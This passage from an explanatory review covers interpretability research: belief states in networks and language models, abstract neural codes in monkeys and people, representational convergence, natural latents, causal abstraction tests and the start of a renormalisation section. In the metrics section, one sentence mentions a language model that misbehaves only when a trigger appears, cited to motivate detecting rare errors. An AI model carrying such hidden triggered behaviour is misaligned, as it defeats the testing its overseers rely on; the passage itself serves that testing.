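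The team interprets this as a built-in preference for splitting the world into parts. The networks may instead learn the strongest patterns first, which here happen to be the separate parts. The experiment doesn't distinguish the two explanations. In these processes, the belief about each part corresponds exactly to the prediction for that part's next output, so the study provides little evidence about whether networks keep extra information about the distant future. Small recurrent networks gave similar results, but the pattern was less clear in larger ones.

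### Interacting agents and unfamiliar cases

In the simplest of these experiments, the parts did not interact, but *Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that respond to each other's actions. It proves that an observer who sees every action can keep a separate belief about each agent without losing any information, provided the agents start out independent. In a transformer trained on two such agents, linear probes recovered both beliefs almost perfectly (R² ≥ 0.992).

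They also tested whether the network uses these beliefs by replacing its belief about one agent with a belief from a different sequence and leaving the rest unchanged. The network's predictions moved about 98% of the way to what an ideal observer with the altered belief would predict. This is the causal evidence the 2024 study lacked, though the method didn't work well for every process they tried.

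The saving from keeping separate beliefs grows with the number of agents. In a version of the game "telephone," where each agent passes a message to the next, separate beliefs about five agents take at most 40 dimensions, while a joint belief takes up to 59,048. Capturing 95% of the joint belief's variation would take 124 dimensions, about 11 times as many as the separate beliefs need. The networks came within one dimension of the number needed for separate beliefs.

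Hiding one agent's actions removes part of this advantage and can force a network to keep track of more, because uncertainty about what that agent did makes the two beliefs depend on each other. When researchers left one agent's actions out of the data in one experiment, the ideal belief grew from 8 dimensions to about 22, and the average for trained networks rose from 16 to 27.

Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that any pair of interacting sequences can be described as two agents in a feedback loop, so finding such a description in a network is not evidence that the network's data came from agents. The description is useful only if it is smaller than the alternatives.

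Most of these studies tested networks on the kinds of sequences they had been trained on, but the transformers of Mohammadpour and Franke combined clues in a setting where they had never been trained to do so. After the attention step, the internal value that tracks the hidden cause is positive, negative or zero, which gives the direction of the evidence but not its strength. Two agreeing clues should make the network more confident than one, and most of this increase comes from a later rescaling step, whose effect depends on how many clues have appeared. In the unfamiliar setting the rescaling was too weak, so the network was underconfident. A network can thus come close to Bayes' rule even if the full probability isn't stored at the point a researcher examines.

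### Do large language models keep belief states?

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test so far in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They gave six open models, the largest with 9 billion parameters, strings of 20,000 letters produced by 40 different hidden Markov processes. They designed 30 of these processes for the study, so those 30 are unlikely to have appeared in the models' training data. The models' predictions stopped improving after 5,000 to 10,000 letters.

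Linear probes then recovered the belief states with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and process, while probes for shuffled or random beliefs failed. For most processes, the activations contained more information about the beliefs than next-token probabilities could provide. For Mess3 they contained no more, as the theory predicts. The researchers also overwrote the part of the activations that held the belief. As expected, the predictions stayed about as good as before when the replacement was a suitable value, and became much worse when it was an unrelated belief.

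This is good evidence that belief states also occur outside tiny networks trained on a single process. It is less clear how much the models rely on them. Qwen3.5-9B typically predicted no more accurately than a simple predictor that uses only the last three to five letters, so much of the information in its activations seems not to reach its output. A probe trained on one process also read the beliefs of related processes better than it should have, which suggests that some of the information is generic. The researchers also chose processes that the models could predict well.

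Strings of random letters are also very different from language. In ordinary text, nobody knows the hidden states, so researchers can't calculate the ideal belief and compare it with the activations, but they can still study the shapes of representations. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Its activations for the seven answers lay on a ring, and distances along the ring had a correlation of 0.99 with the differences between its output probabilities. Moving the activations along the ring shifted the answer through the days in order, while moving them in a straight line made it jump between days that aren't adjacent. The shape of a representation therefore affects behaviour in a real language model. But a weekday is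 an answer the model works out, not a hidden state it is uncertain about, so this experiment doesn't test the theory of belief states.

In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched for belief states in Gemma-2-9B as it processed web text. He looked for groups of sparse-autoencoder features whose combined activity fills a triangle or a similar shape with more corners. Such a shape can arise by accident if each feature responds to a different context, so Levinson tested whether position within the shape predicted the next token better than the best single feature did. Five of the 13 candidate groups passed at least one version of this test, and none of the three randomly assembled groups did.

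Only one of the five also had support from steering. Its corners seem to stand for grammatical person ("I," "you," and "he, she or they"). Even this case is weak, because its steering score was 0.42 while one of the random groups reached 0.36, and an evaluator model couldn't recognise the text belonging to the "you" corner. The group also lost its advantage in the middle of the triangle, where a mixed belief should matter most, so it looks more like a set of categories than a record of uncertainty. Levinson calls the results preliminary and argues that the next step is to build datasets of natural text in which the hidden states are known.

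## Do brains and artificial networks form the same abstractions?

Researchers can calculate the belief states an ideal predictor should keep and then look for them in a network. They can't do this for a monkey or a person solving a puzzle, but they can test whether neurons encode a variable, such as the current rule, in a form that carries over to unfamiliar situations, and whether artificial networks do the same.

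### Testing a decoder in new conditions

Neuroscientists usually call a probe a *decoder*. Even if the brain used an unrelated pattern of activity for every situation, a decoder with access to enough neurons could learn the patterns one by one and sort them into any two groups.

Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, therefore used a harder test, which trains a decoder for a variable in some conditions and tests the decoder in others. The variable counts as abstract if the decoder does better in the new conditions than it would if the patterns were placed at random.

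Suppose two neurons fire at these rates, in spikes per second, in four conditions:

| Condition | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | 2 × neuron 1 + neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context 1, reward | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| Context 2, reward | 8 | 4 | 20 |
| Context 1, no reward | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Context 2, no reward | 6 | 8 | 20 |

The four points form a tilted square when plotted. A decoder trained only on the rewarded conditions learns to compute the last column and output "context 2" when the result is above 15. It then classifies the unrewarded conditions correctly too. This works because the coding directions are parallel, meaning that going from context 1 to context 2 adds 4 spikes to one neuron and 2 to the other, with or without a reward. If the two unrewarded points swapped places, the decoder would get both wrong. Neither neuron specialises in context, so a researcher who looked at them one at a time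 could easily miss the pattern.

In a perfect square, no straight line separates one diagonal pair of corners from the other, so a simple readout can't pick out "context 1 with a reward, or context 2 without." If a third neuron fires one extra spike in just those two conditions, a readout can pick them out, and the context decoder still transfers. This small distortion puts the coding directions slightly out of line, with a cosine of 0.90 instead of 1. Bernardi and colleagues use this cosine as a second measure of abstraction, the *parallelism score*.

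### Monkeys and digits

In their experiment, two monkeys held down a button, looked at one of four familiar images, and then either released the button or kept holding it. Correct responses to two of the images earned a drink. Every 50 to 70 trials, the rules for all four images changed at once, without warning. The monkeys usually responded incorrectly to the first image after a switch, but then did better than chance on images they hadn't yet seen under the new rules. They must have inferred that the context had changed, since they had no chance to relearn the rule for each image.

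The team recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two areas of prefrontal cortex. Four images in two contexts make eight conditions, which can be split into two equal groups in 35 ways. Using activity from just before an image appeared, an ordinary decoder could tell which group the previous trial belonged to for most of these splits in every area. Very few splits passed the transfer test. The splits by context and by reward passed in all three areas, while the split by the monkey's last action passed only in prefrontal cortex.

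The format also changed quickly. In the second after an image appeared, a decoder could still read the context from one prefrontal area with about 90% accuracy, but its accuracy on conditions it hadn't been trained on fell to chance.

When the monkeys were about to make a mistake, transfer for context was 7 to 11 percentage points lower. Ordinary decoding also fell, by 5 to 7 points, but those estimates were much noisier and the drop was not significant. Bernardi and colleagues take this contrast as evidence of a link between geometry and behaviour, but it is too weak to settle whether the monkeys lost the abstract format or lost track of the context.

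The team then trained a small artificial network to classify handwritten digits from 1 to 8 as odd or even, and as above 4 or not. A decoder could read all 35 groupings of the digits from the last hidden layer, but only the two the network was trained to report passed the transfer test. The images give no reason to prefer these groupings, so the task must have produced them. A network that learned a simulated version of the monkeys' task by trial and error also represented context abstractly, though only in some training runs.

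Brains and networks can therefore form the same kind of geometry when a task requires the same variables. The transformers that kept separate beliefs about independent processes are another example. But a shared task doesn't guarantee a shared geometry. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* points out that animals can perform equally well with different strategies, and researchers can detect this difference in the geometry of prefrontal activity.

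### People who work out a hidden rule

The monkeys had trained for a long time before anyone recorded their neurons, so the experiment couldn't show how the geometry forms. *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference* (Courellis et al., 2024) studied a similar task in 17 epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. The patients saw one of four images, pressed a left or right button, and earned 25 or 5 cents if they were correct. Every 15 to 32 trials, a hidden context switched, which reversed the correct button for every image. After one mistake, someone who understands this can get the other three images right on the first try.

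The team divided 36 sessions by whether the patient managed this more often than chance. The 494 neurons recorded in the hippocampus encoded the context abstractly only in sessions with successful inference. Patients in the other sessions still learned the right buttons by the end of each block, and the result held when the team matched the two sets of sessions for accuracy on ordinary trials. The abstract code therefore seems to be linked to inference and not just to performing well. It was also missing on trials where patients made errors.

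Three patients worked out the hidden rule for themselves in the first session. The experimenters explained the rule after that session. In the second session, which used new images, five patients made the inference for the first time, and their hippocampal neurons now represented context abstractly. Four others heard the same explanation and did well on ordinary trials, but they still didn't make the inference, and the abstract code didn't appear.

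*The shape of our thoughts* calls this perhaps its most exciting result, because it suggests that a few minutes of talk can produce the same geometry as learning from experience. It is also the result with the weakest evidence. The five patients provided only 93 hippocampal neurons in the second session, and their transfer result barely reached significance (p = 0.047). The three who learned unaided passed the parallelism test but not the transfer test.

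According to the same account, these effects appeared only in the hippocampus, while the monkeys also had abstract context codes in prefrontal cortex. The difference could come from the species, the monkeys' long training or the particular areas recorded. In the patients, one frontal area did carry the context before each image appeared. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026) had people chase prey and avoid predators in a video game. Single hippocampal neurons responded to mixtures of the player's position, the other characters' positions and the direction of gaze, much like the mixed neurons in the square.

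### Cognitive maps

The hippocampus is best known for its role in navigation. *The hippocampus as a generative model* recounts how the psychologist Edward Tolman found that rats familiar with a maze could infer shortcuts and find new routes when the old ones were blocked. Tolman concluded that they had a *cognitive map*, an internal model that lets an animal predict where an untried path will lead. Later researchers found *place cells*, hippocampal neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular spot. But the hippocampus is also needed for relationships that aren't spatial, such as which objects go together.

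*The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine* (2020) proposes one mechanism for both brains and artificial networks. The model is an artificial neural network that moves through many environments with the same layout but different contents, and learns to predict what it will observe next. One part keeps a location code and updates it from the network's movements, using the same weights everywhere. Another part is a fast memory that links each location to what the network found there.

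Suppose the network starts at a café in an unfamiliar town and walks one block north, one east and one south. It can predict that the café is one block west, even though it has never seen that street, because a step west returns the location code to its starting value, and the memory for that value contains the café. The network can handle a family tree in the same way, because "my mother's brother" is an uncle in every family. After training, some units of the location code resemble *grid cells*, which fire at regularly spaced points, and some memory units resemble place cells.

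The location code is an abstraction because it keeps the relations between places and drops what is at each place. Mice seem to make a similar division. In *Complementary task representations in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex for generalizing the structure*, Samborska, Butler and colleagues gave mice a series of problems with the same structure but different physical layouts. The mice improved from one problem to the next. Neurons in medial prefrontal cortex responded similarly across problems, while hippocampal neurons depended more on the details of each one. This fits the idea of separating structure from contents, but the Tolman-Eichenbaum machine places structure in the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus, rather than in prefrontal cortex.

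### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In all these studies, the task determined which variables were useful. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the much bolder claim that AI models converge on one statistical model of reality as they improve, even if they learn from different kinds of data. The name comes from Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances.

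Huh and colleagues compared vision and language models using 1,024 captioned pictures. For each picture, they found its ten nearest neighbours, meaning the other pictures that a vision model represents most similarly, then did the same for its caption in a language model. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common. A beach photo with two neighbours in both lists scores 0.2, while unrelated models would average about 0.01. They found that larger vision and language models agree more. They also reported convergence on other measures, including *centered kernel alignment* (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of items at once.

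*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that network size alone can raise such scores. CKA between unrelated activations is above zero and grows with the width of the networks relative to the number of items. Depth can also raise scores, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. The number of chances for a lucky match rises from 144 with two 12-layer models to 2,304 with two 48-layer models.

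To correct for this, they shuffle the captions so they no longer match the pictures, then repeat the whole analysis many times, including the search for the best layers. This gives a threshold that scores rarely exceed by chance. If the threshold is 0.30, a raw score of 0.40 becomes (0.40 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30), or 0.14.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between a pair's CKA score and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation between shared-neighbour scores and ability stayed near 0.85. As language models improve, their representations increasingly match those of vision models in which items are close together, but not in how far apart items are. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the *Aristotelian* representation hypothesis. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*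 (2026) adds that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between them isn't simply between local and global structure.

That is still substantial agreement between a network trained on pictures and one trained on text, but it is unclear how fine-grained the agreement is. With only 1,024 items, the nearest neighbours of a dog photo may just be other animals, and two models could share those neighbours while representing breeds differently.

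*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) raises a different objection, based on a comparison of language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Untrained models had a CKA of 0.864 with one another, while trained models had a CKA of 0.612. Trained models were also most similar on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. The paper concludes that this similarity is left over from their common design and data rather than evidence of a common model of reality.

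The first half of that result is a good reason to distrust raw scores, but trained models could still share things they have learned. Untrained transformers start out alike because they pass their input along in much the same scrambled form. Training could move them away from that starting point and towards a new shared structure. A common design also can't easily explain agreement between a model that processes pictures and one that processes captions, because their inputs are completely different.

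Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Invariance before structure*, measured how much networks converge without learning the task. They added a small trainable layer to a fixed random network of 500 units and trained the layer to predict chaotic systems under 100 different settings of the fixed part. Their score is 1 when the amount of information the trained layer encodes about the system's true state doesn't depend on those settings. The score rose from 0.78 to 0.96 during training. It still rose to about 0.85 when they scrambled the targets, so roughly two-fifths of the rise didn't depend on learning the system's behaviour. The score also compares only the amount of information, so it can't distinguish networks that encode equal amounts about different aspects of the state.

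The hypothesis may apply to brains too. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues that if brains approximate the same ideal representation, larger models should match brain recordings better than smaller ones, and models trained on both images and text should match better than models trained on only one. These predictions about degrees of similarity are useful, but they don't identify any particular abstraction that a brain and a model share. The synergy gradient found in both cortex and language models doesn't identify one either.

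### Natural latents

The *natural abstraction hypothesis*, associated with John Wentworth, gives a reason to expect brains and artificial networks to form similar abstractions. It holds that some abstractions suit the world better than others, so very different minds will tend to find them. Everyday language is some evidence for this. A baby can learn a word from a handful of examples, so it must already have picked out most of the things a word might refer to.

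Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn part of the idea into mathematics. A *latent* is a variable that an agent doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. Take two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. A latent Λ is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

redundancy: H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0

Mediation means that the two parts are independent once Λ is known. Redundancy means that Λ can be worked out from either part alone. In practice, both conditions usually hold only approximately. The temperature of the gas in a room is an example of such a Λ. A thermometer in either half of the room gives the same reading, and once the temperature is known, the molecules in one half give almost no further information about those in the other.

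A coin illustrates the conditions. Suppose its bias is either 90% or 10% heads, and the two are equally likely. Two tosses both come up heads 41% of the time, compared with 25% for independent fair coins, because the first toss is a clue to the bias. Given the bias, the tosses are independent, so the bias satisfies mediation. If it is 90%, for example, the chance of two heads is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. A single toss leaves an average of 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the bias, so redundancy fails if X₁ and X₂ are single tosses. If they are batches of five tosses, the uncertainty falls to 0.04 bits, and with batches of ten it falls to 0.003, which makes the bias very nearly a natural latent.

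In the main theorem, two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and both have latents that satisfy mediation. Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever his latent is, if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy.

Redundancy is sufficient because Bob's latent must then determine the coin's bias. Suppose it left open whether the coin favoured heads or tails. Each batch of tosses reveals the bias, so the two batches would still be correlated given Bob's latent, which contradicts mediation. Redundancy is necessary because Bob could use either the first batch or the second as his latent. Both choices satisfy mediation, so Alice's latent must be recoverable from each batch alone. If Alice and Bob both have natural latents, each can work out the other's.

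The theorem also tolerates small errors. Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1. Alice's latent is whether heads or tails came up more often in a batch of 1,000 tosses. Given a second batch, the average uncertainty about her latent is 0.058 bits, nearly all of it from coins that are almost fair. By the theorem, someone who knows the exact bias has at most twice that uncertainty about Alice's latent, or about 0.12 bits.

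### What the theorem assumes

The theorem makes the demanding assumption that the agents agree in their predictions. The networks trained on taxi routes all chose legal turns almost every time but behaved very differently after detours, so the theorem doesn't cover them. The theorem also requires Bob's latent to account for everything that connects the two parts. A network with a bag of heuristics could predict well without any internal variable that does this.

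Alice and Bob must also divide the world into the same parts, because a variable can be a natural latent under one division but not another. In the earlier system, each step replaces a row of bits with a random row of the same parity. Parity is a natural latent if the two parts are the current row and the next one, because either row reveals it and the rows are otherwise independent. It isn't a natural latent if the parts are the individual bits of one row, because no single bit reveals the parity.

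Many pairs of variables have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if each part determines some shared quantity and the parts are independent given that quantity. Even when a natural latent exists, the theorem shows only that a translation is possible, and that translation could be too complicated for a person to find or to decode with a linear probe.

Wentworth and Lorell argue, but don't prove, that learners will probably converge on natural latents. They reason that a natural latent is the smallest variable that explains the connection between two parts, and that systems with limited capacity should prefer small variables. This expectation is reasonable but needs testing on real networks.

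### What would count against convergence

Shared training data is the most obvious rival explanation for this convergence. Most large models learn from overlapping collections of text and images that people chose to produce, including captions written by people, so they may share mistakes as well as correct answers. If models became much less alike when trained on sources with little in common, that would suggest they had converged on human habits of description rather than on the structure of the world. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence of convergence as overwhelming but notes that nobody agrees on what the models are converging towards.

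Similarity scores also don't show that a network uses the structure it shares with another. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) therefore argues that the hypothesis needs a more active, task-based analysis. One such test is *model stitching*, in which researchers feed the output of one network's early layers through a simple adapter into another's later layers and check whether the combination still works. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) treats stitching as a rigorous test of whether two representations are interchangeable. It also notes that researchers have hardly begun to study convergence in models that predict the effects of actions, where two networks could represent the same scenes as similar but predict different results when someone opens a door.

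## How can a proposed higher-level description be tested?

Two networks can have similar representations even if no one knows what either computes. A researcher may instead want to test a specific hypothesis about the computation, such as "this network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third." Barez and colleagues cite recent calls for interpretability research to make falsifiable, reproducible claims. Causal abstraction is a theory of what would make a hypothesis about what a network computes true, and it comes with experiments that can show the hypothesis is false.

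### Causal abstraction

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) builds on definitions that Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern published in 2019. It treats both the network and the proposed description as *causal models*, meaning sets of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. An *alignment* connects the two by giving each variable in the description its own group of neurons and a function that turns the group's activations into a value of the variable. The alignment ignores neurons that belong to no group.

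The simple model is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every intervention that the alignment can translate,

coarse-grained (network after the intervention) = simple model after the matching intervention

If a higher-level description is accurate, intervening and then coarse-graining gives the same result as coarse-graining and then intervening. Carroll and Parola's test for emergence has the same form, but it compares the levels as time passes and requires no intervention. Exact agreement is too much to expect from a large network, so research on language models aims for an approximate version, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains.

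### Swapping activations between runs

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks a certain group of neurons holds the sum of the first two. An *interchange intervention* tests this by copying activations from one run into another. The researcher runs the network on 1 + 2 + 3 and on 4 + 5 + 6, then repeats the run on 1 + 2 + 3 with the group's activations taken from the other run. If the hypothesis is right, the network should now output 12, because the group holds 4 + 5 = 9 and the third number is still 3.

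An output of 12 isn't conclusive, however. Each number in 4 + 5 + 6 is 3 higher than its counterpart, so moving any two of them gives 12. Another swap, with activations from 4 + 6 + 9, separates the possibilities:

| What the copied activations carry | Output after copying from 4 + 5 + 6 | Output after copying from 4 + 6 + 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the first two numbers | 12 | 13 |
| Sum of the last two numbers | 12 | 16 |
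| First number only | 9 | 9 |
| Sum of all three numbers | 15 | 19 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

A failure can therefore show what is wrong with the hypothesis. If the outputs don't fit a simple pattern, the group may mix the sum with something else, or the network may also compute the sum elsewhere. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps that produce the predicted output.

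A perfect score shows that the sum correctly summarizes what these neurons contribute to the answer, but it doesn't show that the network has already done the addition. Neurons that hold 4 and 5 separately would also pass, because later layers add the two numbers anyway. The input neurons for the first two numbers would pass for the same reason.

A description can also predict every output correctly and still fail. Geiger and colleagues describe a small network that finds the larger of two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂, using three neurons. The first holds x₁ − x₂ and the second holds x₂ − x₁, with negative values set to zero. The third holds x₁ + x₂, and the output is half their sum. For 7 and 4, the neurons hold 3, 0 and 11, so the output is 7.

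Geiger and colleagues present "check which number is larger, then copy it" as an abstraction of this network, with the two difference neurons holding the result of the check. This abstraction gives the right answer for every pair of numbers, but it fails when we copy the difference neurons' values from one run into another. In a run on 1 and 9, these neurons hold 0 and 8. If we copy these values into the run on 7 and 4, the abstraction predicts 4, because the copied values indicate that the second number is larger. The network instead outputs (0 + 8 + 11) / 2 = 9.5, which is neither number. A better description is that the network adds the gap between the numbers to their sum and halves the result, which correctly predicts 9.5.

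### Learned alignments

A network may spread a variable over several neurons that also carry other variables. In another of Geiger and colleagues' examples, two neurons store two bits along axes tilted by 20 degrees. The bits 1 and 0 give activations of 0.94 and −0.34, while 0 and 1 give 0.34 and 0.94. Copying one neuron's activation from another run would move part of both bits. If we first rotate the activations back by 20 degrees, each new coordinate holds exactly one bit, and we can swap the bits separately.

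Researchers usually don't know the right rotation, so they learn it with *distributed alignment search*. They reserve some of the rotated coordinates for the variable they are looking for. For many pairs of inputs, they swap those coordinates, rotate the activations back, let the network finish, and compare its output with the simple model's prediction. They adjust the rotation, but not the network, to reduce the mismatch. Then they measure how often the output matches the prediction on pairs they held back.

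### Can any algorithm fit any network?

The definition of causal abstraction allows alignments other than rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if any reversible map is allowed, then under mild assumptions every algorithm that solves a task counts as an abstraction of every network that solves it. Swaps between runs therefore can't rule out any of those algorithms.

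The two most important assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, and that some setting of each layer's activations can produce any given output. Roughly speaking, these assumptions let the map do the computation that the algorithm attributes to the network. Because the activations identify the input, the map can compute any variable the algorithm needs. After a swap, it can select activations that make the network give the algorithm's answer. With such a map, our adder could appear to implement an algorithm that subtracts the second number from the first, then adds the third number and twice the second. That gives the right total, but it is an unlikely account of what the network does.

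The theorem only shows that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps. They used sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm has a single inner variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. With a flexible non-linear map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% on language models with random weights. The method also found the algorithm, with lower accuracy, in small models that had failed to learn the task even after full training.

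With a flexible map, a test can also fail to show which layers of a network store a variable. On a task that asks whether two pairs of inputs are both equal or both unequal, linear maps found the two comparisons easily in the early layers of a small network but not in the third. Non-linear maps found them with nearly perfect accuracy in every layer.

Every kind of map failed on an algorithm that begins by copying one of the inputs. Accuracy stayed near 50%, probably because even the largest map was too small. In practice, then, trained maps can fit far too many algorithms, though not all of them.

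### Replies to the objection

The simplest reply is to allow only linear maps, which Sutter and colleagues recommend when there is reason to think the network represents the relevant features linearly. In the largest language model they tested, with 410 million parameters, the linear map's accuracy rose with the model's during training. The most complex map was nearly perfect from the start, so its accuracy did not show when the model learned the task. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests these maps can learn part of the task too. They will also miss any variable that the network stores in a non-linear form.

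Researchers can instead report how complex the map has to be. As training went on, simpler maps became good enough, which fits the idea that the model's representation of the variable was becoming more accessible. But nobody has a principled rule for how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map. Researchers raised the same question about probes years earlier and never settled it.

Testing the map on unfamiliar cases is more promising. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. A map should still work on new names if it reads a variable the network uses, but there is no reason to expect this if it has memorised how to produce the right outputs. Neuroscientists began testing decoders in new conditions for the same reason. The new cases must differ from the training cases in a relevant way, though, because the maps for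 random networks did generalise to new sentences with familiar names.

These results also suggest repeating the search on an untrained copy of the network as an easy control. If the map does equally well there, the original score is not evidence of anything the network learned.

Sutter and colleagues show that passing the swap test is not enough by itself to establish a higher-level description. This objection is much weaker when the map is simple and keeps working in unfamiliar situations. Othello-GPT comes close to this standard, since a simple linear edit to its internal representation of the board changed the moves it predicted.

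### Checking the metrics on known systems

It is hard to evaluate these tests on trained networks, because nobody knows the correct description in advance. In July 2026, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, instead used ten simulated systems with well-understood higher-level descriptions. They wrote each alignment by hand, then deliberately broke the model, the description or the alignment. Six of the systems were:

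| System | Detailed level | Higher-level description | One way they broke it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 128 interacting particles | Ideal gas law | Made the gas too dense |
| Predators and prey | Individual animals | Equations for the two populations | Set the prey's birth rate 1.5 times too high |
| Gene network | Gene activity in six cells | A signal in one cell switches on a gene in its neighbours | Looked at cells that aren't neighbours |
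| Adding circuit | Transistor voltages | Logic gates | Put in the wrong gate |
| Transformer | Internal states | A program that ranks the numbers in a list | Reversed the ranking |
| 6502 processor | Transistor switches | Instruction set | Fixed one bit of a register at 0 |

The others were two models of heat flow, a magnet and another logic circuit.

One study compared more than thirty metrics. Some check whether the outputs match, while others compare sensitivity to the inputs, measure information, or use probes. A good metric should give almost no error for a correct description and a clear error for a broken one. Metrics based on causal abstraction were best at telling correct descriptions from broken ones. Several information-based and sensitivity metrics gave large errors even for correct descriptions, and many others applied to only a few of the systems tested.

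Méloux and colleagues also introduced the *causal abstraction error*, which is the average mismatch between the two levels over randomly chosen interventions. Unlike interchange intervention accuracy, it allows variables to be set to values that never occurred in another run, and it covers intermediate variables as well as the output. The interventions also disturb the parts of the system that the description leaves out, to test whether those parts are irrelevant.

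They then built six subtle faults that are difficult or impossible to detect by observing normal behaviour. Only the new metric detected all six, and it missed two when run without the step that disturbs omitted parts. In one of those two, the output should copy a variable m, but it also turns on whenever two supposedly irrelevant bits differ. Those bits normally match, so the fault has no effect until someone disturbs them.

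Interchange intervention accuracy caught only two of the six faults. In one that it missed, the system doubles x and then adds 3, while the faulty description triples x, multiplies the result by 2/3 and adds 3. If we copy the middle value from a run with x = 5 into another run, that value is 10 in the system and 15 in the description, but both output 13. Setting the middle value directly to 6 reveals the difference, because the system then outputs 9 and the description outputs 7. It is debatable whether missing this fault is a mistake, since the description becomes correct if its middle variable is in different units, and swaps don't determine the units.

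The test also missed a faulty description that it should have caught. The description omitted the middle variable's effect on the output, so swapping that variable should have changed the system's output but not the description's. The result may therefore depend on how the team implemented the swaps.

The new metric also measures how inaccurate a description is. In a thin gas, the ideal gas law had an error of about 0.02, which grew steadily as the density rose. The van der Waals equation, which accounts for the particles' size and attraction, stayed accurate over a wider range of densities, but both failed at high densities.

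About 30 interventions were enough to detect most of the broken descriptions, but rare errors take more. In one test, a description of the ranking program was wrong only when the first number in the list was the smallest, and the number of interventions needed to detect this grew in proportion to the length of the list. For an error that affects one input in a thousand, it would take about 3,000 random tests to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Rare errors matter for safety because a language model may misbehave only when a particular trigger appears.

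The study provides good evidence that interventions reveal errors that other metrics miss, but weaker evidence about trained networks. Its only neural network was a transformer whose weights a compiler generated from a known program, so nobody had to discover the algorithm. Most of the ten systems also have no omitted parts to disturb, so the evidence for including that step comes mainly from the two faults designed to require it for detection.

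### How this differs from measuring emergence

Causal abstraction tests whether a given description and alignment are right. Measures such as effective information and synergy don't need a hypothesis about what a network computes, and researchers use them to rank coarse-grainings or to find parts that work together. Méloux and colleagues didn't include either measure in their comparison, but these measures can clearly give different results from causal abstraction. As the cholesterol problem showed, merging states that behave differently can raise effective information while giving the wrong odds for each of them. Such a description fails as a causal abstraction. Closure is more similar to causal abstraction, since both require the macro rule to hold whichever micro state the system is in.

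A description can pass the causal test and still explain almost nothing. "The three inputs determine their total" is a valid abstraction of the adding network, but it has no intermediate variables and doesn't show how the network works. Causal abstraction also can't produce new descriptions to test. Measures of emergence could help with both problems by pointing to compact variables worth testing.

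Méloux and colleagues suggest using their metric to guide an automated search for descriptions. They acknowledge that the metric doesn't rule out contrived alignments, and an automated search would make that weakness more serious. Sutter and colleagues' theorem implies that a program free to adjust both the description and a flexible map could eliminate the error on almost any network. The search would need to limit the map from the start and test the result on unfamiliar inputs that it never uses for fitting.

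## Can renormalisation guide interpretability?

Researchers can use causal tests to reject a bad higher-level description of a network, but they still have to come up with a good one. Physicists use *renormalisation* to find such descriptions systematically for magnets, fluids and other systems with many parts. They coarse-grain the system, rescale the result and repeat, which reveals the quantities that still matter at larger scales. Some physicists and AI safety researchers now want to build interpretability tools on this method.

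### A chain of spins

The simplest example is a long row of atoms, each with a *spin* that points up or down. Neighbouring spins tend to agree, and the *coupling* K sets how strongly. Each pair of neighbours contributes a factor of e^K if they agree and e^(−K) if they don't, and the probability of an arrangement is proportional to the product of these factors.

To coarse-grain the chain, we remove every second spin and add up the contributions of its two possible states. Suppose K is 1. If both neighbours of a removed spin point up, the total is e² + e⁻², or 7.52. If they point in opposite directions, the removed spin agrees with one and disagrees with the other whichever way it points, so the total is 1 + 1 = 2. Agreement between the two remaining spins therefore has 3.76 times the weight of disagreement. A direct coupling K′ between them would give a ratio of e^(2K′), so K′ is 0.66. In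 general,

tanh K′ = (tanh K)²

where tanh K, which rises from 0 towards 1 as K grows, is the correlation between neighbouring spins. The remaining spins form the same kind of chain with twice the spacing. Rescaling means taking the new spacing as the unit of distance, and then we can repeat the whole step:

| Steps | Spacing in original units | Coupling K | Correlation between neighbours | Strength of a weak field |
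|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.010 |
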